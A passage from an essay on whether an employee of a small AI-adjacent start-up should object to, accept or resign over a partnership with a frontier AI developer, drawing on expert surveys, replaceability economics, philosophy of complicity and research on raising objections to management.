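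The ranking also doesn't show how much the levels differ in risk. Another participant in the discussion guessed that 40 people joining a company that makes supercomputer chips not optimised for neural networks would be less risky than one person going into AI capabilities research. That participant would have preferred concerned people to avoid even operating systems and compilers, unless doing so put them at a significant personal disadvantage. Someone else advised against such avoidance, arguing that nobody can know which field will make AI dangerous, so refusing to work in any one of them achieves little and can mean giving up a career. This argument is stronger against avoiding compilers than against avoiding a laboratory whose stated aim is human-level AI.

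### What the experts disagreed about

For *Anonymous advice* (2022), 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it considered best informed whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. It knew that they held a range of views. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers anonymously, judging them to be probably a reasonable sample of opinion. Because the sample was small, half of those asked didn't reply, and the answers had no common scale, the survey is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many experts accept each one. Most of the answers also concern jobs at AI laboratories.

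In the most useful answer for an AI-adjacent company, one expert distinguished bottleneck work from applications. Bottleneck work removes an obstacle to human-level AI, chiefly by making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. Examples include better model designs, training methods and chips. The expert advised people to avoid such work unless it clearly helped alignment or came with careful safeguards, and thought that applying machine learning to a real-world problem deserved less scrutiny. The start-up's image recognition is an application, so it passes this test easily. A partnership might not, because the expert also asked whether a project would encourage others to invest in bottleneck work or spend more on training.

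80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction. It thinks that making models larger contributes most to dangerous progress, and that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and building applications contribute less, though good products attract investment that can pay for more fundamental progress. It lists companies that build AI products without advancing the frontier among the alternatives to a job at a frontier developer. The distinction is less clear than it was, because a firm that only builds applications can also sell its internal records as training material for more capable general models.

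Other experts disagreed about how much harm capabilities work does. One thought it directly hastened the destruction of everything, and that this completely outweighed benefits such as influence over other researchers. This expert argued that some alignment problems take a fixed number of years to solve. If a problem needs ten years even with human-level AI to study, and humanity would survive only five years after inventing it, work has to start well before then, and faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for it. Another expert saw considerations of similar size on both sides. If advanced AI arrives earlier, there is less time for alignment research, but there may also be fewer organisations building the most dangerous systems when it matters most.

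Two more experts disagreed about how much one person matters. One argued that the field is small and that top researchers and engineers can each account for a large part of its progress. The other thought that one more engineer or researcher usually has a small effect, which benefits can easily outweigh. Both could be right if a few people contribute far more than the rest. An employee whose firm plans to lend staff to a developer therefore has reason to ask who will go, because one exceptional engineer could matter more than the whole contract.

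Several answers would reassure the start-up employee about the existing business. One of the most pessimistic experts advised readers to work for a company that does not advance frontier capabilities, release its code openly or draw new entrants into the field. The start-up seemed to fit this description before the partnership came up. But the same expert objected to making AI companies look very profitable, which a well-publicised partnership might do.

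The survey also contains the best-known estimate of one person's contribution. An expert who favoured a broad range of careers noted that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase the field by about 1 part in 6,000. The expert thought the benefits of safety-minded people learning from other fields and influencing organisations were likely to be much larger.

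This estimate is crude because it gives every author the same weight, counts many people whose research has little to do with frontier models, and leaves out engineers who publish nothing. Even a small share of the risk can also mean many deaths. If a year of the whole field's work added the same invented percentage point of extinction risk, 1 part in 6,000 would be nearly 14,000 expected deaths. The argument therefore needs large benefits as well as a small share. The expert also believed that bringing dangerous AI slightly closer would do fairly little harm to safety at that time, and said that the argument did not apply to major laboratories or funders. 80,000 Hours, which quoted the estimate in its own advice, was wary that people could use such reasoning to justify unethical acts, but would not say that the reasoning was always wrong.

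### Whether someone else would do it anyway

Many people would object to all of these estimates by saying that refusing changes nothing. The commenter who told the start-up employee they had no choice predicted that a rival would adopt the large developers' models if the start-up did not. If so, customers would go to the rival if the start-up refused, and the developer would collect much the same fees.

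That is plausible for ordinary access to a model, which any company can buy. It is much less plausible for things only the start-up has, such as its images and its engineers, because a rival can't supply them. The argument is therefore strongest for loose ties, which were already the least worrying.

The same reasoning, which 80,000 Hours did much to popularise, applies to the employee's own job. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have done most of them, the first one's true impact is smaller than 100 lives. 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that people's direct impact was typically close to zero for this reason, and had used the idea as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs, but it later apologised for doing so.

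80,000 Hours later corrected this, saying that replaceability reduces a person's impact by an unknown amount. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary. The person it chose was presumably its best candidate, so the next one would probably do the work less well. That next candidate would also give up some other job to take this one. 80,000 Hours pointed out that if a job seems to do a lot of harm, the true impact could be half as large and still be a lot. Its later advice adds that high salaries and fast hiring at frontier developers suggest a shortage of talent. This last point applies only partly to a small company selling software to heavy industry, which may find ordinary engineers more easily.

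How much one person's refusal reduces employment depends on the labour market. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014), in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, stressed the industry, its regulations, and how strongly workers and employers respond to wages. In the simplest model, one refusal reduces employment by *d*/(*s* + *d*) of a job, where *d* now measures how strongly employers respond to wages and *s* how strongly other workers do. If employers will fill a fixed number of posts at any wage, *d* is zero and every refuser is replaced. If both sides respond equally, each refusal removes half a job.

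In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) tested what happens when people can refuse work that most of them consider wrong. In their first experiment, 240 participants in Zurich played a game that showed whether they would lie for money at others' expense, then competed for paid jobs over 15 rounds. The job in some groups was to give someone false advice that was likely to reduce a donation for treating children with malaria, while in others it was to give honest advice.

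People who had lied in the game asked for the dishonest work 91% of the time, and the rest did so 62% of the time. Simulated employers hired for fewer jobs as wages rose, so other workers did not fully replace those who refused, and refusals reduced the amount of harmful work. The groups filled fewer than four jobs a round on average, compared with a predicted six.

A second experiment, with 354 participants, removed this effect. Every group filled exactly four harmful jobs, and computer-simulated workers took any that people would not do at an acceptable wage. Workers in these jobs passed on a false statement about gun deaths and moved donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. They could give up 0.2 Swiss francs of their pay to move 0.4 francs instead of 0.6. Someone who cared only about results should have wanted the job, since refusing it would not prevent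 any harm and taking it let them reduce the amount moved.

Participants who had been honest in the earlier game still asked for the job less often than those who had lied, 79% of the time against 97%. When they did get work, they were more likely to pay for the better outcome, at 40% against 16%. These last two figures combine the harmful job with a beneficial version, in which workers could pay to move more money to the gun-safety charity. Under full replacement, a conscientious person who refuses may therefore leave the work to someone who will do it more harmfully. Schneider and colleagues concluded that participants mainly wanted to avoid involvement in the work, a motive discussed in the next section.

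Their data on the Swiss labour market suggest that such feelings might also affect actual wages. After adjusting for differences in workers and industries, the researchers found that industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid about 7% to 15% more, depending on which industries they included and who rated them. They note that some unobserved feature of those industries could explain the gap.

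Applying this to an AI partnership requires some care because nearly all participants in the second experiment had reason to dislike the work (only about 12% considered the transfer of donations ethical), whereas many colleagues at the start-up probably see the partnership as ordinary business. If most engineers see it that way, a company can replace one who leaves without raising pay, and the situation resembles the second experiment. If the objection spread among people with scarce skills, refusals would start to raise the company's costs. An employee can get some idea of how hard they would be to replace by finding out how long it took to fill the last few comparable jobs.

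### Whether to ignore indirect effects

One person who replied to the start-up employee argued that someone who is happy with the direct effects of their work should not worry about the indirect ones. The reply quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's maxim that people should presume "second-order effects to be dwarfed by first-order ones in magnitude" until there is substantial and repeated evidence otherwise. The maxim grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic, when some policymakers resisted or mishandled safety measures.

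The maxim is a sensible guard against long chains of speculation. For example, the start-up signs a contract, the developer looks more successful, a competitor gets worried, both the developer and the competitor rush, and one of them skips a safety test. Each step is possible, but the effect could shrink at every one. If an employee's whole case against a small cloud contract depends on such a chain, a strong presumption against that case is fair.

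It is less clear what counts as a direct effect. Helping heavy industry recognise objects in pictures is one, but so are paying the developer and giving it data. The survey expert who expected capabilities work to hasten destruction also put direct effects first, but reached the opposite conclusion about what to do. People can't use the maxim to settle whether a partnership is harmful if they can choose which of its consequences to call indirect.

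Indirect effects can also be large. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more powerful models to safety measures. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies within about a year, apparently under its influence. The two larger competitors' policies may have mattered as much as Anthropic's, whatever the policies achieved. A start-up of under 100 people has far less influence over developers, so this example is better evidence about deals between large companies than about the employee's case.

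Anyone who adopts the maxim should also apply it to the reasons for staying. Gaining influence over the partner one day, or using a higher salary to fund safety research, would be an indirect effect too. An employee who dismisses race dynamics as speculative but counts on future influence applies the maxim only when it suits them.

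## Moral reasons that do not depend on making a difference

Suppose the founders tell the start-up employee that the partnership will go ahead even if the employee resigns, and that an enthusiast will probably take over the job. If that is true, resigning may not reduce the danger from AI. Many people would still feel that they shouldn't do the work. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether this feeling is a good reason to refuse or a kind of vanity, and many of their examples involve weapons.

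### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams invented the best-known example for his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), a debate with Smart. Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. In the example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons.

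George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George refuses, the post will go to a man without George's scruples, who is likely to push the research faster. The older man wants George partly because this rival alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

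A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, and would think the answer obvious, since his family would gain and the weapons would probably arrive later. The Zurich experiment in the previous section offers some support for the older chemist's argument, because honest participants who took the harmful work tended to do less harm.

Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong because it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. A utilitarian holds George responsible for the rival's research too, because George could have prevented it. What George ought to do then depends on other people's plans, and the advice might be the opposite if the rival were lazy instead of zealous.

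Williams distinguished commitments, such as abolishing chemical weapons, from aims that people can give up when doing so would have better results overall. Someone may have built a life around a commitment, and Williams thought it absurd to demand that they set it aside whenever another person's plans change which action would have the best results. This demand would cut people off from their own convictions, and so attack their integrity in the literal sense.

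Utilitarians reply that George's refusal is self-indulgent squeamishness, because he keeps his hands clean while his children suffer and the weapons get built sooner. On a strict utilitarian view, his discomfort should count for nothing, because if taking the job is best, he is mistaken to feel bad about it. J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the other half of the book, made the more general charge that it is heartless to put a moral rule above preventing avoidable suffering.

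Williams answered that the charge of squeamishness works only on someone who already sees his feelings as unpleasant experiences to weigh against other things. George sees his reluctance as a sign that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is mistaken.

I don't think this fully answers the charge of heartlessness. If George's refusal hastened a weapon that killed thousands, their families could fairly complain. Williams took this kind of complaint seriously in another example, where a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty prisoners by shooting one himself. He thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, and suggested it might matter that the people at risk are actual and present, not hypothetical or in the future.

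The victims of an AI catastrophe are hypothetical in this sense, even though most of them may already be alive. That makes the employee's case more like George's. But if staying would clearly save lives, integrity would be a weak reason to leave.

Integrity can also favour staying. Williams's examples of commitments include a person, an institution and a career, as well as a cause. The start-up employee's job and friendships at work may also be commitments, in which case the employee would give up something important by either staying or leaving.

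### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to the utilitarian side, but he thought people were too quick to use the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will". Glover (1975) observed that this excuse is very hard to dispute if only consequences matter, and he accepted that an action isn't wrong if it makes no difference. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that much of his paper is about how often people wrongly believe their actions make no difference.

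Some people fall for what Glover called a size illusion. They notice that their donation won't end a famine and conclude that it won't make a significant difference to anyone, although it might save a life. Others treat gradual harms as if they had a sharp threshold. Another vote changes nothing once a candidate has a majority, but each contribution to pollution makes it slightly worse, even if nobody can measure the change.

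Glover illustrated gradual harm with 100 bandits who steal lunch from 100 villagers, each of whom has a plate of 100 beans. A bandit who takes a whole plate has deprived someone of lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager notices any single theft, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit has still done harm equal to one lunch, and he called this the principle of divisibility. By the same reasoning, a firm that supplies a little training data can't claim to have contributed nothing just because nobody could detect its effect on the finished model.

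The principle of divisibility is less helpful if another bandit would have taken the missing bandit's place. But an action can still have side effects, such as the spirals Glover described. When a political party loses support, voting for it looks like a waste, so it loses more. A vote for a losing party may therefore do some good by slowing its decline. Similarly, if other suppliers to heavy industry copied the start-up's partnership, the decision would matter more than the start-up's own fees suggest.

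Glover was less impressed by the question "what if everyone did it?", because the answer depends on how you describe the action. The same employee's objection could be described as refusing to buy AI or as refusing to give frontier developers exclusive data. The world would lose many useful products if every firm stopped buying AI, but much less if every firm only withheld exclusive data.

He also saw a danger in his own position. If people believed that seemingly wrong acts were fine whenever they made no difference, they would use bad arguments to excuse terrible behaviour. He raised the possibility of keeping the doctrine secret from most people. An employee who would rather stay may likewise be tempted to accept a bad argument that staying makes no difference.

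### Taking part in what a group does

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at Berkeley, rejected the assumption that people are accountable only for the differences they make. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of one of his talks, describes his main example, the 1945 firebombing of Dresden. About 1,000 Allied planes with 8,000 crew killed tens of thousands of civilians. The same number would have died if 999 planes had flown, so each crew member could truthfully say that he had made no difference. If that excused them, nobody would be accountable for the deaths.

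Under Kutz's complicity principle, I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally take part in their wrongdoing or the harm they cause, regardless of how much difference I make. *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2000) treats intentional participation as enough to make someone accountable in some form, but the appropriate response depends on their position. The account of Kutz's talk suggests that the bomber crews owed regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, but that nobody should accuse them individually of homicide.

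In Kutz's sense, someone takes part when they act with the intention of doing their share towards a collective end. If I buy the wine and you buy the cheese, we are both acting for the sake of the picnic. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018) discusses one of Kutz's examples that is closer to an AI-adjacent company. An engineer designs control modules that his employer puts in consumer products and, he has reason to believe, in land mines. Kutz counts the engineer as complicit even if he is sceptical about the company's aims, because he keeps working with it.

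Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, does university research that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on what Miriam could bring herself to believe, since some people are very good at deceiving themselves. She asks instead whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the organisation's rules and aims. By this test, the start-up employee could say "I make software that recognises objects" as long as the partner only rented computers to the company. If joint development became the company's main project, that description would no longer be adequate, however sincerely the employee believed it.

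Buying from a developer may differ morally from joining its race. Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) deals separately with facilitation, where someone helps others do wrong without intending to promote it, and with harms that many people cause without acting together. An ordinary customer of an AI developer fits one of these categories better than they fit the case of the bomber crews. Staff who work with the developer towards a shared goal are more like the crews.

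The race between developers is a difficult case for Kutz because the competitors have no common plan. The account of his talk compares such problems to the Washington Beltway, where everyone drives too fast and at least one person dies each day. A driver who slowed down alone would make the road slightly more dangerous. The account leaves open whether a driver who speeds along with everyone else is complicit in the deaths, and the same question applies to the developers.

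### Three employees of one firm

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or might help to cause, someone else's wrong. They distinguish it from carrying out the wrong together, which makes people full partners, and from overlooking a wrong without affecting it. The contribution need not decide the outcome. A back-up assassin who never fires still contributes, because he would have mattered if the first assassin had missed.

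*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely the person acts, and on whether they know that they are contributing and that the main act is wrong. Badness is how wrong that act is. Contribution covers how essential the person's part is, how close it comes to the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the person made the plan or followed it. Shared purpose is how much the person wants what the wrongdoer wants. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility, so they bear no blame under the formula.

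Suppose that the frontier race is seriously wrong, with a badness of 1. This score and those below are invented for illustration. The start-up signs a partnership that commits it to building on one developer's models and spending a minimum amount. The engineer and the accountant both fear advanced AI, while the executive has heard the arguments and half believes them.

| Factor | Executive who negotiates the deal | Engineer who integrates the model | Accountant who pays the bills |
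|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.5: acts freely, but doubts the danger | 0.8: believes in the danger, but might lose the job by refusing | 0.8: the same |
| Contribution | 0.8: makes the plan and could stop it | 0.3: follows the plan, and others could undo the work | 0.05: does routine work for every supplier |
| Shared purpose | 0.4: wants the partner to prosper | 0 | 0 |
| Blame | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

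The executive has the worst score despite being the least convinced that AI is dangerous. With the engineer's beliefs, the executive would score 0.96. Those beliefs also raise the engineer's own score, since a colleague who did identical work with a responsibility of only 0.2 would score 0.06. The formula therefore assigns more blame for the same work to people who understand the danger. Refusing to find out does not avoid that blame, because culpable ignorance counts as knowledge in this framework, as Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*.

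Tasks matter more than job titles. If the engineer prepared the company's labelled images for the partner to train on, their contribution would be much greater, because it would be so hard to reverse. An accountant who helped design a spending commitment that the company couldn't get out of would be helping to make the plan.

The formula is crude because it doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness, so the shared-purpose part assigns as much blame to an enthusiast for a minor wrong as to an enthusiast for an atrocity. A review of the book, also titled *On Complicity and Compromise*, calls the framework "a bit clunky" but praises it as useful for thinking through a predicament.

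A high score doesn't mean someone should resign. The review mentions Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while saving more than a thousand Jews. Lepora and Goodin think complicity can be the best choice in a bad situation, but that it gives a person "a case to answer", meaning they have to justify their actions.

Stanbury and colleagues apply this to doctors in commercial fertility clinics that promote expensive extra treatments without good evidence that they work. A doctor who provides these treatments owes a moral response, which might mean challenging the clinic, reducing their own involvement, or raising concerns while openly explaining why they continue. A doctor who doesn't provide them, but knows that colleagues do and says nothing, is acquiescent rather than complicit and still has some responsibility to act. The start-up employee would be in much the same position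 if they kept to image recognition and stayed silent about the partnership.

### Napoleon's army and the pledge

People on the forum have given similar reasons, mostly without the philosophers' terms. In the 2022 discussion about which companies are safe to work for, the participant who would have preferred people to avoid even work on compilers compared AI research to Napoleon's army. The army offered most young Frenchmen outside the nobility their best chance of status and security, but it also spread death across Europe.

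The participant thought a man who cared about this should stay out rather than join in the hope of limiting the damage from inside. He should also avoid learning skills mainly useful to the army, and consider joining a movement to ban it if that had a chance of success. The participant added that refusing AI work is a much smaller sacrifice, because the modern economy offers many other jobs.

This comparison fits a developer's own researchers best. Most employees of an AI-adjacent company are more like bootmakers who may sell to both farmers and the army, and a bootmaker has less reason to close the shop than a recruit has to refuse to fight. The comparison is also weaker because Napoleon's victims were real and visible, while people still dispute whether AI will kill on that scale.

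The participant objected to working for a company that does capabilities work as a plan for improving the world. They made a large exception for people who already had the skills, if this was their most efficient way to support themselves or their families.

The participant who had advised against avoiding whole fields of work called AI progress a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a shared resource but everyone loses if they all do. In this participant's view, stopping AI progress would require everyone to coordinate at once, and the companies will hire somebody anyway, so it is better if they hire someone who cares about safety.

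This explains well why selfish people won't abstain, but it is weaker as moral advice. Suppose one person loses 100 units of welfare by abstaining, but saves 10,000 others from losing a twentieth of a unit each. A selfish person won't abstain, but someone who counts everybody equally will, because the others avoid losing 500 units in total. Abstaining alone is pointless only if it achieves nothing until nearly everyone abstains, and even then Williams and Kutz would see reasons to refuse.

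The participant who made the commons argument didn't think it excused everything. If a company did something egregiously stupid, such as releasing a dangerous system without isolating it, the participant thought its employees should do everything in their power to stop it, from complaining to the boss to chaining themselves to the server.

Another participant in the discussion wanted a better reason to refuse than a feeling that the work was "icky". On some theories of rational choice, you should decide as if you were choosing for everyone who reasons in the same way. If all these people refuse to cooperate with harmful organisations, the organisations will be at a disadvantage, even though one refusal would hardly affect them. The participant therefore suggested a public "adequacy pledge". Researchers and engineers would promise to work only for organisations that were adequate on all six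 dimensions of Yudkowsky's guidelines, and companies could see how many skilled people cared about those dimensions.

The participant also considered letting signatories join the best available organisation if none was adequate, but thought this worse. That rule would put less pressure on the companies, because at least one would always qualify.

A pledge has an advantage over resigning quietly, because executives can count the signatures before they decide. But it coordinates only people who already see a danger, and many of the start-up's engineers probably don't. Employees of AI-adjacent companies would also need different terms. A promise never to work for a developer's customer would rule out much of the software industry, so a promise not to help improve a partner's general models would be much easier to keep. No such pledge seems to have become established.

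### Duties that favour staying

An employee who thinks only about AI risk may overlook the people who depend on them now. George's children are suffering from the lack of a second good income, which is a serious but not decisive reason for him to take the job. The duty to support dependants weighs much more heavily on a sole earner with a sick child than on an engineer with savings and three other offers. For most people, this duty is a reason to find another job before resigning, not to stay indefinitely.

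Employees also have obligations to their colleagues. Glover observed that someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote adds nothing to other people's work. A senior employee who leaves a small company halfway through a project is more like the person who stops pushing. The employee owes colleagues reasonable notice and a proper handover, but they have no right to expect the employee to stay for good. If a customer's safety depends on software that only this employee understands, the handover matters even more, and a sudden resignation could do more immediate harm than the partnership.

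An employee who leaves also gives up their voice in decisions. 80,000 Hours suggests that employees can help act as an organisation's "conscience", especially at a smaller company, although it advises against taking a job at a frontier developer mainly to do that. The start-up employee already had the job and the founders' attention, so this reason to stay is stronger for them. However well such influence works, it can't justify staying if the employee never raises the objection.

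### Whether there is any wrong to take part in

Many of the start-up's employees would probably say that selling ordinary software built on a frontier model isn't wrong, so there is nothing to be complicit in. The inference is valid, because both Kutz's principle and Lepora and Goodin's formula assume that somebody is doing something wrong or harmful. If developers are running a legitimate business, working with them is legitimate too.

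The fertility clinic comparison gives this view some further support. Stanbury and colleagues set aside unproven treatments that informed patients want and that are unlikely to do much harm. They think people need to discuss whether such treatments are wrong before asking who has a duty to resist them. Informed people disagree at least as much about frontier AI, although those who fear extinction would not consider the possible harm small.

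The view is most convincing for ordinary purchases. If every payment to a company with one dangerous project made the buyer seriously culpable, then everyone who pays for a chatbot would be seriously culpable. Lepora and Goodin could reply that these customers are complicit only to a negligible degree, but that would make little practical difference.

A company with a harmless product can still enter a harmful partnership. Its image recognition might prevent accidents in a factory while its data helps a developer build something much more dangerous. 80,000 Hours reports that some people think it is never acceptable to speed up AI progress while nobody has a plan to make it safe. An employee who holds this view would object to what the partner does with the data, even if they are proud of everything their own company sells.

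### When leaving becomes a duty

The case for a duty to leave is strongest when an employee's own job would contribute substantially to what they believe is a grave wrong, and the employer won't give them other work. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it otherwise. On this view, the duty is to stop doing the work, so a transfer within the company could be enough.

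Integrity mostly gives a person permission to refuse. It defeats the argument that George must take the job because a worse man would otherwise get it, and the similar argument that the employee must stay to keep an enthusiast out. It doesn't show that colleagues with different commitments should refuse too. A strong reaction doesn't settle the matter by itself either, since Williams wanted people to begin by trying to understand such reactions.

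Someone who is slightly complicit must respond in some way, but rarely has to resign. The accountant could reasonably leave, or stay and raise concerns about the deal with the executives. Duties to a family may excuse someone who keeps doing work they think is wrong while they look for another job. The excuse gets weaker as other jobs become available or as the work becomes more important to the developer.

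If the start-up signs an ordinary cloud contract, these reasons permit the employee to resign but don't require it. If the founders instead assign the employee to improve the partner's general models and won't let them decline, and the employee still believes such models could kill everyone, they should leave as soon as they can support themselves and their dependants without the job.

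## Putting objections and conditions to management

Before resigning, the employee can try to get a contract they could accept. The founders have already listened to them and haven't made a decision, so there is still a chance to win concessions.

### How managers react to objections

Managers tend to think less of people who challenge their plans. In three studies published in 2012 and summarised in Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*, the management researcher Ethan Burris compared challenging suggestions, which aim to change a policy, with supportive ones, which defend it. In the first, which collected data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, people who made challenging suggestions got worse performance ratings. In the second, 45 business students and professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing practice. They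 rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less inclined to adopt the idea. In the third, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned supplies for a bookshop chain's new music department. Members who challenged more tended to get lower evaluations and less support for their suggestions.

The restaurant study's results could simply mean that weaker performers complain more. But readers in the second study knew the employee only from a written description, so the challenge itself probably lowered their opinion. None of the studies involved a moral objection. Founders might respect one more than a complaint about procedure, or they might hear it as an accusation.

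NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes an exception, found in a survey of 315 pairs of leaders and employees in China and an experiment with 528 American adults. Leaders generally gave less power to challengers, whom they saw as a threat, but not if the challenger also helped them a great deal, for instance with a heavy workload. This fits the view of 80,000 Hours that criticism is usually "far more powerful coming from a high performer", although being helpful to the boss isn't quite the same as being good at the job. *Say it as it is*, a 2018 paper on suggestions for change, found that managers in two American studies accepted direct suggestions more often when the speaker was credible. In a Chinese study, directness worked for people who were polite.

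Friendship with the founders may help less than expected. University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* reports on experiments with 214 employees and 55 leaders. Employees who got on well with their leader were less likely to raise concerns about risk, and leaders were most receptive to such concerns from senior people they did not feel close to. The start-up employee was senior but probably also close to the founders, and could easily have softened the objection so much that nobody noticed it. Asking for a proper meeting is safer than raising the objection over dinner.

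### The first conversations

The best time to speak is before the founders have told the investors or the partner what they want. After that, changing their minds causes them some embarrassment and costs them money. The employee should start with the founder who will negotiate the deal and ask when the decision will be made. *Agency to implement voice* (Burris et al., 2022) found that employees gained more from speaking up to people with the position and competence to act, so a sympathetic team leader is a poor substitute for that founder.

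An objection also needs an alternative. In a 2012 study summarised in the Institute for PR's *Organizational Dissent*, 364 employees recalled a complaint they had made at work. They thought offering a solution was effective and appropriate, while logical argument was appropriate but less effective. Explaining AI risk from first principles may therefore work less well than proposing a solution. However, the study recorded employees' impressions rather than what managers did.

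80,000 Hours warns that arguing badly about catastrophic risk can make caution itself look unconvincing. But if an employee talks only about costs and dependence on one supplier, the founders won't know the real objection and may solve the wrong problem. They could, for example, return with a cheaper contract that lets the partner train on the company's images. The employee can explain the danger in a few sentences and then list the terms that would make the deal acceptable.

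In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026), who was a safety researcher there, describes trying to stop Google from selling AI to the Pentagon without binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He expected that a plea not to sign a bad deal would only produce a bad contract that looked better, so he wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules. To make the terms easier to accept, his draft gave Google's cloud business two of the seven seats on a review body and limited any delay to ten days.

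On April 1, 2026, Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Some of their subordinates liked it but said an answer would take months. Before the end of April, the press reported that Google had signed. Turner had much less access to decision-makers than the start-up employee, and Google was negotiating with a government that had just punished a rival for refusing. Still, anyone making such a proposal should ask who will answer it and get a date for the answer that falls before the signing.

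Turner also regretted asking for too little. He had left the surveillance of people who aren't American citizens out of an earlier petition to improve its chances. In the later proposal, he included minor provisions that he could do without. That tactic is riskier among friends, who may wonder afterwards which of the other requests were sincere. The start-up employee would do better to ask first for the outcome they want most, and suggest the next best only if the founders refuse.

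### What to ask for

The requests below run from the largest to the smallest.

| Request | What it costs the firm |
|---|---|
| No deal | The discount, technical help and publicity on offer, and some of the investors' goodwill |
| Another supplier | Engineers' time to test and move, and perhaps higher prices or weaker models |
| A non-exclusive contract | Part of the discount, and the upkeep of software that works with two suppliers |
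| No transfer of data for training | Whatever the partner would have paid for the data, often nothing |
| A review date and exit clause | A smaller discount, and a few days of management time |
| Public safety expectations of the partner | An awkward conversation, and embarrassment if the firm later ignores them |
| A role away from the joint work | One fewer engineer on the project |

Keeping the data is probably the best bargain, since the firm may give up very little.

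Founders may want a non-exclusive contract for their own reasons. *Your Vendor Is Your Competitor*, a newsletter essay, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic now have ventures that install the developers' models in other companies' operations. A software firm that can run on only one developer's models therefore depends on a possible competitor. A firm that can switch developers can tell customers that it works for them, not for the developer.

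An exit clause should also specify which of the partner's rights end with the contract. BCLP's *Where dependence sits* reports, for example, that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032. If a start-up licensed its images on similar terms, the partner could still be benefiting from them years after the start-up stopped paying it.

A company of under 100 people can't make a frontier developer change its safety policy. It can publish what it expects of its suppliers, such as prompt reports of serious incidents, and promise to reconsider the contract if they fall short. This would put almost no pressure on the developer, but it would give the founders a respectable reason to end the contract later. Moving the employee to other work has even less effect on the risk if a colleague takes over, though it does address the employee's objection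 to taking part.

### Whether to mention leaving

The employee may not have to mention leaving. In an article on Hirschman, Lowenstein (2025) writes that even in a marriage, the unstated possibility of leaving gives requests urgency. Lowenstein adds that people can leave after speaking up, but can't use their voice once they have left. That favours trying persuasion first.

How much an employee can win by threatening to resign depends on what the founders expect to lose by refusing. Suppose losing the employee would cost the start-up $500,000 in hiring, delays and missed sales. If the founders think refusing a request would raise the chance of a resignation from 10% to 50%, refusing has an expected cost of $200,000. They then have a financial reason to grant any request that costs less than that, such as a shorter contract, but not to give up a partnership worth $1 million. If they expect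 the employee's love of the job to limit the increase to 5 percentage points, the expected cost falls to $25,000. Gehlbach reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model in *A Formal Model of Exit*, finding that leaders concede less when loyalty makes it harder to leave.

The founders have reason to make a concession only if they think it will make the employee more likely to stay. So the employee has to convince them both that he or she would leave over this issue and that meeting the conditions would be enough to prevent it. Savings and another job offer help with the first. A short, fixed list of conditions helps with the second, because founders who meet one demand and then hear a new one will stop believing that anything is enough.

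Employees in *Speaking up competently*, a 2005 survey, rated threatening to resign as the least competent way to disagree with management. But in *Hot or cold*, Sinaceur, Van Kleef and colleagues ran three negotiation experiments by computer and found that threats won more concessions than anger did. Krakovsky (2012) describes their advice as making overt, well-timed threats. These findings need not conflict, because a threat can win a concession and still damage a working relationship. The experiments compared threats with anger, not with a calm proposal, and the other party was simulated, so participants didn't have to work with it afterwards.

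Timing may reconcile the two. The Institute for PR's *Upward Dissent* summarises a 2009 study of 190 employees who had raised the same issue with a supervisor at least three times. They mostly began with facts and solutions, and turned to threats or went over the supervisor's head when the problem wasn't dealt with. The start-up employee could follow the same order, but shouldn't wait until after the signing to say that they might leave, because the founders could then fairly complain that nobody had warned them.

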